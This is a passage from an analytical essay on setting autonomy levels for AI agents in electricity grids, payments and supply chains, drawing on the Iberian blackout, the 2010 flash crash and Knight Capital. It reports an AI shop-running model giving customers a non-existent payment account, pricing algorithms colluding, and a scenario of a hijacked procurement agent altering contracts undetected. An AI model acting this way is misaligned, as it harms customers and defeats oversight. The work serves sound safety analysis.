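where f₀ is the normal frequency, ΔP is the lost power and S is the total capacity of the generators still running. H is how many seconds the energy in their spinning parts could supply that capacity. Suppose an isolated grid has 30 gigawatts of generators running, H is 3 seconds, and it loses 2.5 gigawatts. The frequency falls by 50 × 2.5 / (2 × 3 × 30), or about 0.7 hertz per second. European grids start disconnecting customers automatically at about 49 hertz, and this one would get there in a second and a half if nothing else responded. Controllers at power plants and batteries therefore raise output as soon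 as the frequency drops.

Dispatch happens over minutes, with software calculating which plants should run and how much power each should produce. Control room operators supervise the software, switch lines and handle problems. They try to keep the grid able to survive the loss of any single large component, a standard known as the N-1 criterion. Planners work years ahead, deciding where to build lines and whether a new power plant or data centre can connect.

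A large control centre is in the top class under CIP-002, yet the most urgent functions in its region run without approval. Companies can accept this because each device involved does one narrow job under a fixed, tested rule. An AI agent that chose among many actions in the same fraction of a second would be much less predictable.

### What AI does in grids in 2026

Energy companies have used AI for decades, as Kroposki (2025) of the National Laboratory of the Rockies points out, and most of it still predicts or advises. In *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), the Texas grid operator ERCOT describes machine learning that improves forecasts and gives operators real-time recommendations. Walton (2026) reports in *Machine Learning Curves* that ERCOT is also working with MIT on machine learning for connection planning. Larson (2026) reports in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid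 Burden* that the US energy department's Genesis Mission is funding tools to speed up connection studies and support operators.

Closed-loop control, in which an AI system reads the state of the grid and sends commands itself, appears to be much rarer. The dispatch agent in Xinchang does this on local lines. In the United States, PNNL, a national laboratory, lists a research project applying reinforcement learning to real-time emergency control. PJM, which runs the largest American grid by customers served, held its first annual summit on applying AI to its work only in October 2026 (Khan, 2026, *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO*).

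NERC, the North American reliability body, has published a white paper on AI in real-time operations. According to the American Public Power Association's summary, the paper links interest in AI to the grid's growing complexity. The paper isn't binding, but NERC's mandatory standards require companies to staff their main control-room positions with certified operators. A company would need a change in the standards to replace those operators with an AI agent, but not to give them an AI adviser.

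Regulators often don't know which functions already depend on AI. On 17 September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission ordered electricity, gas and water utilities to list every use of AI in their operations within 60 days and to disclose their AI policies. According to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*, the commission named invented answers, misconfiguration, cyber attacks and "functional brittleness" among the risks. Utilities must report twice a year and state whether each system uses classical machine learning or generative AI, according to The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026).

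The known uses in New York are fairly modest. Consolidated Edison uses AI for customer service and inspections, and the New York Power Authority has used it to analyse drone data on vegetation. An inventory is still a good start, because nobody can trace the effects of a system they don't know about. It would be more useful for setting limits if each entry also listed what the system can change and who can stop it. Some utilities may struggle to provide this, since one expert told Wilden that most could not reconstruct what an AI system had read and done, or why.

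### What a grid company can undo

A dispatcher can reverse most switching commands in seconds, but restoring power after a large blackout takes hours or days. Replacing a destroyed transformer can take much longer. Manufacturers build the largest ones to order, and in recent years buyers have often waited two years or more. A company with a suitable spare can avoid most of that wait, but the largest transformers weigh hundreds of tonnes, and moving and installing one may still take weeks or months.

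Relays are set to disconnect customers if that will save a transformer, because an outage of a few hours is better than losing the transformer for years. But if many devices protect their own equipment at the same moment, they can black out a country.

### The Iberian blackout

On 28 April 2025, more than 50 million people in Spain and Portugal lost power. A panel of 49 experts published its final report on 20 March 2026. Experts from two unaffected grid operators led the panel, according to *28 April 2025 Blackout*, a summary by ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators. The times below come from ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) and POWER Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, except for the time of the 12:26 order, which comes from *The Iberian blackout* (Ferrandon-Cervantes and Alvarez-Bustos, 2025).

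| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03 to 12:22 | Power swings back and forth across the grid in two episodes. Operators reduce exports and reconnect lines, which calms the swings but raises the voltage |
| About 12:26 | The Spanish operator orders more conventional generation in the south, which needs an hour and a half to start |
| 12:32:00 | Voltage begins to rise at many places |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, and the grid loses 355 megawatts |
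| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz disconnect, with a loss of 727 megawatts |
| 12:33:17 | Wind and solar plants in several provinces disconnect, with a loss of 928 megawatts |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France disconnects and the grid collapses |

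The cause was excess voltage, which had never before blacked out a European grid. Voltage depends largely on reactive power, energy that moves back and forth between lines and equipment without doing useful work. Lightly loaded lines raise the voltage by producing reactive power, and generators can lower it by absorbing that power. Spanish rules required most wind and solar plants to absorb reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output. At a ratio of one to five, for example, plants that cut their output by 500 megawatts also stopped absorbing 100 megavars of reactive power, regardless of the voltage.

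Large renewable plants cut their output by about 500 megawatts just before the cascade. Some conventional plants also absorbed less reactive power than the rules required. As the voltage rose, protective devices disconnected generators, which then stopped absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further and more generators disconnected. Spain allowed its 400-kilovolt network to reach 435 kilovolts at times, but some generators were required to stay connected only up to that voltage, which left little or no margin.

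Operators could have lowered the voltage with shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power, but only about 58 percent of that capacity was connected at 12:32. They had disconnected some reactors minutes earlier, when the swings briefly pushed the voltage down, and had to reconnect them by hand. An assessor would normally rate disconnecting a reactor as easy to reverse. But the grid collapsed 27 seconds after the first large disconnection, before operators could decide to reconnect the reactors and do it.

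### Restarting a dead grid

Most power plants need electricity for their own pumps, fans and controls before they can produce any, so a grid company can't simply switch everything back on after a blackout. It can bring in power from a neighbouring country or use plants that can start by themselves, which engineers call a black start. For example, a hydroelectric plant can use a battery or diesel generator to open its gates, then energise a nearby line and supply a small group of customers. Staff then add more plants and customers in small steps, and join this isolated network to others once their frequencies and voltages match.

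The frequency of a small island is easily disturbed. If an island has 200 megawatts of generators and H is again 3 seconds, connecting 20 megawatts of demand makes the frequency fall by about 0.8 hertz per second until the generators respond. The same 20 megawatts would barely change the frequency of the continental grid. Rooftop solar panels that reconnect without warning can also disturb an island's frequency.

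Spain and Portugal restored power after the 2025 blackout using both connections to neighbouring grids and black starts, in which plants start without outside power. A line from France carried power again at 12:44, eleven minutes after the collapse, according to *2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout*. Balkan Green Energy News reports that hydroelectric plants in the Duero basin and elsewhere started themselves and formed the first islands. Black-start attempts failed in several regions, including Galicia and Andalusia, and operators had to restore those regions from neighbouring areas. Some plants didn't start, and voice communication failed at some generators and local network companies. Portugal restored its grid by 00:22, and Spain restored its transmission network by about 04:00. The last customers waited around 17 hours, according to UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026).

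The failed attempts are a reason to keep AI in an advisory role during a restart. A model could suggest which line to energise next, but it might depend on a data centre or a phone network that has no power. National grids rarely start from nothing, so there is also little real experience to learn from. The panel recommended realistic black-start tests every three years and at least 24 hours of voice communication that doesn't depend on public networks. A company could use the same tests to check that its staff can restart the grid with every AI system off.

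### Whether faster control would have helped

Some faster automatic control probably would have helped prevent the Iberian cascade. The panel recommended automatic switching for shunt reactors, and its simulations show that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) reports that France's grid operator already automates about half of its comparable equipment. In Sweden in 2022, 35 such devices switched automatically during a seven-second fault and helped prevent a collapse. Voltage in Spain began to rise 57 seconds before the first large disconnection, so automatic switching would have had time to act.

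Automatic reactors might still not have been enough. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, considers reactors too inflexible to make up for power plants that fail to control voltage continuously, and it blames the plants. EPRI puts more weight on how the operator ran the grid. Both accounts need some caution, since Red Eléctrica was defending its own conduct, and Iberdrola and Endesa, which have power plants in Spain, paid for EPRI's review. The panel found fault on both sides, and its recommendations include continuous voltage control by generators and automatic reactors.

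Other automatic devices made things worse. The panel found that some generators' protection systems disconnected them at voltages they were required to withstand, or without the short delay that would have let a brief spike pass. Automatic load shedding, which disconnects customers when the frequency falls, worked as designed but could not stop the collapse. According to Enlit, the Spanish government's report concluded that load shedding may have pushed the voltage higher, because it left the lines more lightly loaded. But heise online's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula* notes that the automatic separation from France protected the rest of Europe.

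The devices that helped and the ones that did harm were all fast, but only the helpful ones had rules suited to an overvoltage. None of the panel's main remedies for the final minute needs AI, because a simple controller can compare a voltage with a limit and connect a reactor.

AI might have been more useful earlier in the day. The first significant voltage variations came at about 10:30. The extra generation that the operator ordered at 12:26 needed an hour and a half to start, so an order by 11:00 would have brought it online before the cascade. Rouco Rodríguez, Echavarren Cerezo and Lobato Miguélez, in *The prologue of the Iberian Peninsula blackout on 28th April 2025*, also found voltage instability in the preceding week, so a model would have had some warning signs to learn from.

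But the operators already knew part of the problem. In recordings that EPRI reviewed, they discussed the shortage of voltage-controlling plants in the south and said the market's practice of running the cheapest plants first was an obstacle to starting more. It isn't clear whether they believed they had the authority to override it. If they believed they didn't, a better warning would have changed little.

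### The case for more autonomy

Complexity is a better argument for AI than speed, which mostly supports fixed-rule devices. EPRI counted more than a hundred manual switching actions affecting voltage on the morning of the blackout. Control-room software typically checks the grid's condition every five or ten minutes, so an operator who switches several lines between checks is working from outdated information. CIGRE, an international association of grid engineers, cites data overload and the mental strain on operators as reasons to consider machine learning.

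A fast model could estimate the effect of each step before an operator takes it, and it wouldn't need permission to send commands. Its advice would be only as good as the simulations behind it. EPRI warns that existing training simulators can't reproduce some of the new behaviour of grids with many solar and wind plants, so an AI trained on them would miss the same behaviour as the operators who trained on them.

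The argument that AI autonomy is needed to manage the growing number of small generators is harder to rebut. Just before Spain's grid collapsed, demand on its local networks appeared to rise by about 317 megawatts, partly because rooftop solar systems were switching themselves off. If these systems accounted for the whole rise and each had been producing 5 kilowatts, more than 60,000 of them switched off. No dispatcher could instruct that many systems one by one. An AI agent that coordinated them could make many small adjustments instead of a few large ones.

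However, operators could neither see nor control most of these systems, and neither could an agent until somebody installed the measurements and connections. The panel's more immediate remedy was to require small solar systems to stay connected through brief voltage spikes. If one agent later controls them all, a single fault in its model could change all their output at once. A company should therefore use software that the agent can't change to limit the total change in output it can make. A cap of 50 megawatts every five minutes would still allow 600 megawatts an hour, more than the 500-megawatt reduction that preceded the Spanish cascade, so the company would need an hourly cap too.

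### The case against

Rare events are the main technical worry. In February 2021, record cold pushed winter demand in Texas to 69 gigawatts, compared with 57 in a typical winter and 67 in an extreme one, according to Kroposki. A model trained on earlier winters would have had to extrapolate, and the Iberian blackout had no precedent in Europe. People also struggle with events they haven't seen, and EPRI notes that experienced operators formed their habits on grids that behaved differently. Human inexperience weakens the objection to AI advice, but it is a poor argument for AI control, because a person who notices that the situation is strange can slow down or ask a colleague, whereas a model may give a confident answer without detecting anything unusual.

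An AI agent that can switch power lines gives intruders another way to switch them. Grids without AI are also vulnerable. In 2015, attackers took over grid control systems in Ukraine and opened circuit breakers. Limits that operate independently of the agent can protect against both intruders and mistakes, provided an intruder can't reach the limits through the agent. This is hard to ensure when the agent and the limits share a network, so a grid company should be able to disconnect the agent and run the grid without it.

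Operators may also lose skill if they spend years approving an agent's suggestions. Their training is already uneven. EPRI found no common European standard for certifying them and reports that some grid operators rely entirely on training on the job. Regular shifts without the agent would preserve some practice, and simulator exercises could cover emergencies that are too dangerous to stage. Both cost money, and managers may be tempted to cut them once the agent has worked well for a few years. A regulator could prevent this by making the agent's permit depend on the exercises. It would make sense for some exercises to include wrong advice from the agent, because operators in the 2003 blackout trusted an alarm system that had failed silently.

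### Levels for six functions

The limits below use Feng and colleagues' level 1, where the dispatcher decides every step, and level 4, where the agent needs approval only for consequential actions. The permit should list those actions.

The strictest limit applies to the main transmission network. Spanish operators could easily have disconnected each line they reconnected, but the reconnections and the cut in exports together raised the voltage across the country. A mistake on local lines usually affects only a district, so the Xinchang agent's commands could qualify for level 4, though the company still has to trace what those lines supply. Sharma and Pursiainen would require approval for any network reconfiguration, which is safer but would lose much of the benefit where staff have tested a small set of local changes.

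| Function | Time available | Highest level for an AI agent | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disconnecting faulty equipment | Milliseconds | None, though AI may propose relay settings for engineers to approve | Fixed rules already work, and a mistake can destroy a transformer or start a cascade |
| Controlling frequency and voltage | Seconds | Level 4, only to adjust targets within a narrow range that engineers have tested | Fixed-rule controllers can respond without AI, and the range limits the harm from a bad target |
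| Dispatch and switching on local lines | Minutes | Level 4, with caps on the total change per hour and per day | A dispatcher can usually reverse a mistake before it spreads |
| Switching and emergency measures on the main network | Minutes to hours | Level 1 | Steps that are reversible one at a time can together destabilise a country's grid |
| Restarting a dead grid | Hours to days | Level 1, with a tested procedure that needs no AI | Small islands collapse easily, communications may fail, and a wrong command can kill a repair worker |
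| Forecasts and planning studies | Hours to years | Level 4, with a person approving plant schedules and new connections | A study changes nothing by itself, but a wrong one can leave a region without enough voltage control |

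## Setting levels for payments and supply chains

Banks and card companies already let software approve payments and trade shares without human sign-off. Undoing mistakes is a different problem for them than for a grid company, because the law deliberately makes some payments irreversible.

### Why settlement is final

A card payment goes through three stages. In authorisation, the shop's bank asks the customer's bank whether it will pay, and the answer comes within seconds. In clearing, the banks exchange records and work out what they owe each other. If one bank owes another €5 million and is owed €4.8 million, clearing can reduce this to a single payment of €200,000. In settlement, that money moves between the banks, often through accounts at the central bank. Very large payments usually go through a real-time gross settlement system, which settles each one individually and immediately.

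Suppose a bank fails in the afternoon and a court cancels the payments it made that morning. The banks that received the money have already passed it on, so now they are short too. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive 98/26/EC* (1998) makes settlement irreversible to prevent such a cascade. Payment orders that entered the system before the insolvency proceedings opened remain binding, and nobody can revoke an order after the moment set by the system's rules.

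Since an authority can't make AI agents safer by making settlement reversible, it has to catch their errors before settlement or arrange for compensation afterwards. The directive allows compensation because it doesn't cancel claims arising from the underlying deal. A supplier who receives €60,000 by mistake may still have to repay it, but the refund is a new payment and depends on the supplier still having the money.

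Card networks have a routine for such refunds. A customer can typically dispute a payment for about four months, and if the dispute succeeds, the shop's bank returns the money. Instant transfers have no such routine. Banks in the euro area must deliver them within ten seconds, and a thief can empty the receiving account soon afterwards. Since October 2024, British banks have had to reimburse most people whom fraudsters trick into sending a domestic transfer, up to £85,000 per claim, with the sending and receiving banks splitting the cost. This rule spreads the loss but doesn't reverse the payment, and it covers only fraud. If an agent paid the wrong plumber by mistake, its user would have to ask for the money back.

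Under CPSS and IOSCO's *Principles for financial market infrastructures* (2012), operators of systemically important payment systems should also be able to resume critical operations within two hours of a disruption, even in extreme scenarios, and finish settlement by the end of the day. National Law Review notes that they should still use judgement after a cyber attack, because restarting too early could spread it. If a critical function in such a system runs on an AI model, staff need a fallback that they can start within two hours without the model, since an outage like that of AWS in 2025, which lasted about seven times that long, could make the model unavailable.

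### Fraud checks and the flash crash

When a customer taps a card, the bank's fraud-scoring software estimates the chance of fraud and immediately approves or declines the payment without human review. Suppose one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, and the software catches 80 percent of the fraud but also blocks 0.5 percent of genuine payments. Out of a million payments, it blocks 800 fraudulent ones and 4,995 genuine ones, so about six in seven blocked payments are genuine. Most of the customers affected can confirm their identity and try again. Freezing an account is a different function because it can immediately stop someone from receiving wages and paying rent.

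Most uses of AI in finance are less autonomous than this. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) cites a 2024 survey by British regulators, which found that 55 percent of financial firms' AI uses involved some automated decision-making, but only a small share were fully autonomous.

Share trading shows what can go wrong when software acts faster than people can follow. At 2:32 p.m. on 6 May 2010, with American markets already falling, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. Its program aimed to make up 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, and sold all the contracts in 20 minutes. In an earlier sale, the company had combined manual trading with programs that took account of price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell, according to the official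 findings reported in MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010).

The volume target created a feedback loop. High-frequency trading firms, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, began passing the contracts back and forth. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster. In 14 seconds these firms traded over 27,000 contracts but ended up with only about 200 more than they started with. The futures price fell more than 5 percent in four and a half minutes. At 2:45:28 the exchange's software paused trading in the contract for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then rose, even though the program went on selling until about 2:51.

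Individual shares were still falling. Many trading firms had their own automatic pauses, which gave staff time to check whether the prices were real. *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash* (Berman, 2010) describes firms that did not know what was happening and thought it prudent to withdraw. Each pause protected the firm that used it, but together the pauses removed most of the buyers. Procter & Gamble shares fell by 36 percent, and some other shares sold for a cent. Designers of AI agents often have them stop and ask a person when something looks strange. That is sensible for one agent, but thousands of agents stopping at the same moment can itself cause a failure.

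After the close, exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60 percent away from their 2:40 level, something banks can't do with settled payments. Trades at half price missed that threshold and still stood. Trading firms later told investigators that not knowing which trades would be cancelled had affected their willingness to trade. An undo function can make a crisis worse if people have to guess when it applies. Regulators approved clearer rules that September.

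Regulators also introduced circuit breakers, which stop trading automatically when prices move too far. The table follows *New Measures to Address Market Volatility*, a bulletin from the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American markets regulator.

| Circuit breaker | Trigger | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Pause in one share, from June 2010 | The price moves 10 percent within five minutes | Trading stops for five minutes |
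| Price bands, which replaced it from April 2013 | The price reaches a band around its recent average, 5, 10 or 20 percent away for most shares | No trades outside the band, and a five-minute pause if the price stays there for 15 seconds |
| Halt across the market, under the revised rules | The S&P 500 falls 7 or 13 percent in a day | Trading stops for 15 minutes, unless it is already 3:25 p.m. |
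| Closure of the market, under the revised rules | The S&P 500 falls 20 percent in a day | Trading stops until the next day |

The bands improve on the original pause, which began only after a bad trade, by blocking such trades before they happen. But circuit breakers protect market prices, and a single firm can ruin itself without triggering a market-wide halt.

### Knight Capital

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of American share trading. In July 2012 a technician installed new code on seven of its eight order-routing servers but missed the eighth, which still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. When the market opened on 1 August, customers' orders activated the old function. The function no longer counted the shares it had already traded, so it kept sending orders. It produced over 4 million trades from 212 customer orders in about 45 minutes, according to the SEC's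 *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight lost more than $460 million.

Knight's system sent staff 97 emails about the error before the market opened, but they weren't designed as alerts, and staff generally didn't read such messages. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but no software enforced it. The positions eventually reached about $6.65 billion. If they grew at a steady rate, they passed the limit in about a second. Senior staff noticed the positions building up at the opening, but their monitoring screen didn't show the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. Engineers trying to fix the problem made it worse by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly.

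Human monitoring failed here because people could see the problem but had no quick way to stop it. A simple program that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it could have halted the server almost immediately. The law already required such controls, and Knight paid a $12 million penalty for lacking them. The Los Angeles Times reported that the losses pushed the firm to the edge of bankruptcy. Knight merged with a rival the next year.

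Neither the selling program nor Knight's router was an AI agent. Both followed simple rules, so requiring an agent to behave predictably would not have been enough to prevent either event. Each program needed a limit on its total output that worked independently of the program.

### Central bankers test an AI cash manager

A bank's cash manager decides how much money to set aside for the day's large payments and when to send each one. *A competitive multi-agent model of interbank payment systems* (2007) explains that setting money aside is expensive, but a bank that sets aside less has to wait for incoming payments before it can send its own. Software with fixed rules already handles many small, non-urgent payments.

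In *AI Agents for Cash Management in Payment Systems*, Aldasoro and Desai (2025) tested whether a general-purpose model could do more of this work. Aldasoro works at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, and Desai at the Bank of Canada. They described situations to OpenAI's o3 model, which had no special training, and repeated each question ten times.

| Situation | Usual answer | Runs with that answer |
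|---|---|---|
| The bank has $10. Two $1 payments are waiting, and an urgent $10 payment may come next | Delay both small payments | 10 of 10 |
| The bank has $10. Payments of $1 and $2 are waiting. It has a 90 percent chance of receiving $2 now and a 50 percent chance of an urgent $10 payment next | Send only the $1 | 9 of 10 |
| The bank must choose its starting funds for three periods, with $5 likely to arrive in each of the first two | Set aside $5 | 8 of 10 |

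The answers were consistent but not necessarily right. Even when the chance of an urgent payment was only 0.5 percent, the model delayed both $1 payments in all ten runs. Delaying $2 for certain to avoid a 0.5 percent chance of delaying $10 makes sense only if delaying an urgent dollar is at least 40 times as bad as delaying an ordinary one, and the question included no such figure.

Sending only the $1 payment was also a poor compromise. If the expected $2 arrived, the bank could have sent the $2 payment and still had $10. If it didn't, sending even $1 would leave the bank short. Aldasoro and Desai acknowledge that this choice was not fully optimal.

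In the last situation, the model chose well for a partly wrong reason. The summary of its reasoning treated a shortfall as a risk only if both incoming payments failed. In fact, the bank would be short if the urgent payment came (a 90 percent chance) and at least one of the incoming payments failed (a 1 percent chance for each). The chance of a shortfall was therefore 0.9 × (1 − 0.99²), or about 1.8 percent. Setting aside $5 was still the cheapest choice, so someone who checked only the answer would have missed the mistake.

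Aldasoro and Desai also had an agent complete a questionnaire by itself. Some questions described suspicious instructions, such as several $50 million transfers from a client who normally sent $1 million to $5 million. The agent tended to refer these to a person. Newer models would probably do better on all these tests. But the questions stated most of the probabilities, which a real cash manager has to estimate, and each test involved only one bank.

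The decisions of individual banks matter most. Suppose two banks have $10 each and each owes the other $2. If both pay, both still have $10 and can make an urgent payment. If both use a model that delays payments, $4 of payments sits in the queue and neither bank is any safer. With many banks, these delays can lead to gridlock, where every bank is waiting for another bank's money.

Financial officials worry about such behaviour on a larger scale. The International Monetary Fund warned in 2026 that agents with similar models and signals could act in unison and strain the system, according to Payment Expert (2026). The Financial Stability Board, which advises the G20 governments, raised similar concerns in 2024 about correlated behaviour and dependence on a few suppliers. The mechanism is plausible, but the IMF also described the use of agents in payments as experimental. The flash crash makes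 the warnings more credible, because the firms that withdrew then were using different software, and a shared model could make their behaviour more alike.

### Spending limits and consent for agents

Payment companies are building ways for people to let agents spend their money. Google's AP2 protocol gives merchants a signed record, called a mandate, of what the user authorised. In the version Google published in September 2025, a user could approve an exact basket and price, or set conditions and let the agent buy later. *AgentBank* (2026) reports that card networks have released comparable frameworks. Another protocol, x402, lets agents pay for each online request in stablecoins, which are digital tokens that aim to hold the value of a currency such as the dollar.

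A mandate helps settle who pays when something goes wrong because it records what the user agreed to, but it doesn't show whether the agent's purchase was sensible. A spending limit caps each user's loss but not the total across everyone who uses the same agent. If a faulty update makes a popular shopping agent waste each user's $200 monthly limit, a million users lose $200 million. The provider should have its own limit on total hourly spending across all users, which staff can raise during a holiday sale.

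Pooling money creates a similar problem. *AgentBank* proposes a software bank in which agents spend claims on a common reserve instead of each keeping money in a separate wallet. In simulations, this reduced idle money by 52 to 77 percent. But a common reserve can run out if many depositors withdraw at once, and agents can do that faster than people can. *AgentBank* estimates how quickly automated depositors would exhaust the reserve. A short delay on large withdrawals would give staff time to respond, though it would make the deposits less useful as money.

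### Ordering, stock and the bullwhip effect

Supply chains have no equivalent of settlement finality, and most mistakes in them take days to do harm. A shop orders goods from a wholesaler, who orders from a distributor, who orders from a factory. At each stage, someone decides how much to order, which route to use, and how much stock to keep in case deliveries are late or sales rise.

Small changes in sales tend to grow as they travel up this chain, which economists call the bullwhip effect. Suppose every firm keeps two weeks of stock and forecasts demand from the average of the last four weeks. A shop that normally sells 100 boxes a week sells 120 in one week. Its four-week average rises by 5, so it needs 10 more boxes in stock and orders 130. The wholesaler applies the same rule to that order and orders 145. The distributor then orders about 168. A 20 percent rise in sales has become a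 68 percent rise in orders to the factory, even though every firm followed the rule correctly.

Chen, Drezner and colleagues (2000) calculated how much more orders vary than sales under rules like this one. If sales are independent from week to week, the ratio of the variances at each stage is

1 + 2L/p + 2L²/p²

where L is the number of weeks of demand that the stock has to cover, and p is the number of weeks in the average. With L = 2 and p = 4, the ratio is 2.5. Over three stages it is 2.5³, or about 15.6. If the shop shares its sales figures with everyone, the ratio falls to 8.5, so sharing data helps but doesn't remove the effect.

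By the same formula, an AI agent could make orders in the chain steadier or more volatile. An agent that processes orders faster might reduce L from 2 to 1, which lowers the ratio for one stage from 2.5 to about 1.6. An agent that reacts more strongly to the latest sales has the same effect as a shorter average, and if p falls from 4 to 2, the ratio rises from 2.5 to 5. A better forecast could avoid this, but only if the agent can tell a lasting change from a busy week. A cap on week-to-week changes in order size would limit the damage, as long as a person can lift it when demand really jumps.

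### Stock as reversibility that a company buys

Spare stock gives people time to notice a mistake and correct it. Suppose a medicine wholesaler sells €10,000 of a drug a day and keeps 20 days' supply, and a new delivery takes 12 days. If an agent wrongly cancels an order just as it is due, staff have 8 days to notice and reorder before patients go without. At a storage and financing cost of 20 percent a year, each extra day of supply, which gives staff one more day to reverse the mistake, costs €2,000 a year.

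An agent that tries to reduce costs has a reason to reduce this protection. If it cuts the supply from 20 days to 14, it saves €12,000 a year and leaves staff only 2 days to catch an error. The accounts show an immediate saving, and no loss appears until an order fails. A bank's spare cash serves the same purpose, and an agent could cut it for the same reason. People should therefore set the minimum level of stock or cash, and the agent should have no permission to change it.

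Stock doesn't protect against every error. Fresh food spoils, and a small supplier that loses its largest order may close before the customer notices the mistake. A company can also lose the systems it needs to find its goods, as happened in the NotPetya cyberattack, and full warehouses are then of limited use.

### Trials of agents that buy, sell and negotiate

The published trials are mostly small. Van Hoek, DeWitt and colleagues, some of whom worked at Walmart, reported in the Harvard Business Review in 2022 that software negotiating for Walmart in a Canadian pilot reached agreement with 64 percent of suppliers and saved an average of 1.5 percent. Walmart's managers had set the terms the software could offer. Part of the saving came at the suppliers' expense, so it overstates the gain to the supply chain as a whole.

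An agent with wider freedom did worse. In spring 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI, let a Claude model run a small office shop for about a month. The model chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers. It sold some goods below cost, gave discounts to people who asked for them, and for a time told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. The shop lost money, but the losses largely stopped in a second round with newer models and better tools, which suggests that the tools around an agent matter as well as the model.

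In simulations by Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), simple learning programs that set prices against each other came to charge more than competing firms would, without exchanging messages. When one cut its price, the others punished it with a period of low prices. The result may not fully carry over to real markets, which have more firms and less predictable customers, but it is still a serious problem for anyone who judges a pricing agent by its profits.

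Security agencies are more worried about attackers. In the five-country guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe an invented procurement agent with broad access to a company's payments, email and contracts. The company checks these permissions only when it installs the agent, and other agents come to rely on its output. An attacker takes over a minor tool the agent uses, then changes contracts and approves payments. No alert goes off, and the records look normal because a trusted agent made every change.

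The example shows why a spending limit is not enough, though it can't show how often such attacks would happen. An attacker who can change a supplier's bank details can divert payments that the company intends to make. The agent that negotiates with suppliers should not be permitted to edit their bank details or approve payments, and a person should confirm any change of details by phoning a number the company already had.

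### Whether errors show up in money

People who favour autonomy in payments and supply chains argue that mistakes there quickly show up as losses, so operators can measure them and have a reason to act. This is a good argument for some functions, which record mistakes more clearly than most public offices do. A wrong trade appears in a firm's accounts within seconds, and a company can compare an agent's purchases with market prices every day.

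The loss from an agent's error may appear in someone else's accounts. When fraud software wrongly declines a payment for medicine, the bank sees a possible fraud prevented, while the pharmacy loses a sale and the customer goes home without the medicine. Some errors even look like successes, as when pricing programs raise profits by avoiding competition or an agent cuts emergency stock and the accounts show a saving. An operator who rewards an agent for its financial results would encourage both.

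Small payment errors are also easier to absorb than large ones. A card company can spread the cost of a few thousand wrong payments over all its customers, so the break-even rule suits it well. Nobody can spread the loss this way if the payment system itself stops, because every bank is affected on the same day. Such a failure is more likely when banks share a model, and settlement finality prevents them from simply reversing what the model did.

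The case for autonomy is strongest where each error is small, the operator bears the loss, and a limit enforced outside the agent caps total losses. Many payment and ordering functions meet these conditions, or could with fairly cheap changes.

### Levels for seven functions

The limits again use Feng and colleagues' levels. At level 1 a person decides every step, and by level 4 the agent needs approval only for listed actions.

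| Function | Highest level for an AI agent | Limits and reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Approving or declining card payments | Level 4 | A person must confirm a frozen account within a day, because a freeze can stop wages and rent |
| Settling payments between banks | None, though AI may look for anomalies | Fixed rules already work, and settlement is final |
| Timing a bank's large payments | Level 4 for non-urgent payments below a set size | A person approves larger or unusual payments and sets the minimum cash reserve |
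| Paying on a customer's behalf | Level 4 within a signed mandate | The customer approves new recipients of instant transfers, and the provider caps total spending by all its agents |
| Reordering stock and routing freight | Level 4 | Software caps weekly changes in orders, and people set minimum stocks |
| Choosing suppliers and changing their bank details | Level 1 | One change can divert many payments, and the records may look normal |
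| Dividing scarce essential goods, such as medicines | Level 1 | Somebody goes without, and extra stock arrives too late to help them |

The level for timing large payments is the most debatable. Central banks could reasonably keep agents at level 1 for this task until someone has tested many of them together, because a trial at one bank can't show whether agents at different banks would cause gridlock. A cheap way to test this would be to simulate dozens of banks, some using the same model and some not. If payments slow down as more banks share a model, the central bank could limit how much of the day's payment value any one model handles.

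Reordering also needs a different rule in an emergency. When a drug is running short, each pharmacy's agent has a reason to order extra, and the combined orders make the shortage look worse than it is. The wholesaler should then stop filling orders automatically and have a person decide which hospitals and pharmacies receive the drug.

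## Setting levels for benefits, courts and elections

A family that loses its food aid can't apply to a different government, whereas a customer whose bank wrongly declines a card can often pay another way. Public offices can also take money from people's bank accounts, remove voters from the register and send people to prison. The law therefore requires public offices to do more than make correct decisions.

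### What a decision needs besides accuracy

A benefits office can be right about a claimant's income and still act unlawfully when it stops the payment. It needs a law that lets it stop payments on those grounds. It must give reasons specific enough for the claimant to dispute, such as which month's income looks wrong. The claimant must be able to reply and to appeal to someone who can overturn the decision. An official must also answer for the result, which an AI agent can't do because nobody can sue it or vote it out of office.

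Hearings also catch mistakes, because the claimant may be the only person who knows that a job ended in March or that an employer reported the wrong figure.

American courts decide whether a hearing must come before a benefit is stopped partly by what the person could lose while waiting for one. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court required states to offer a hearing before they stop welfare payments, because someone who wrongly loses them may have nothing to live on during an appeal. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Court let the government stop disability benefits first and hold the full hearing later, partly because those benefits don't depend on financial need. Courts now weigh the person's loss, the chance of a mistake, how much another safeguard would reduce that chance, and what it would cost. This test is close to the break-even rule for reviewing an AI agent's actions.

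### Robodebt, the Dutch benefits scandal and Michigan

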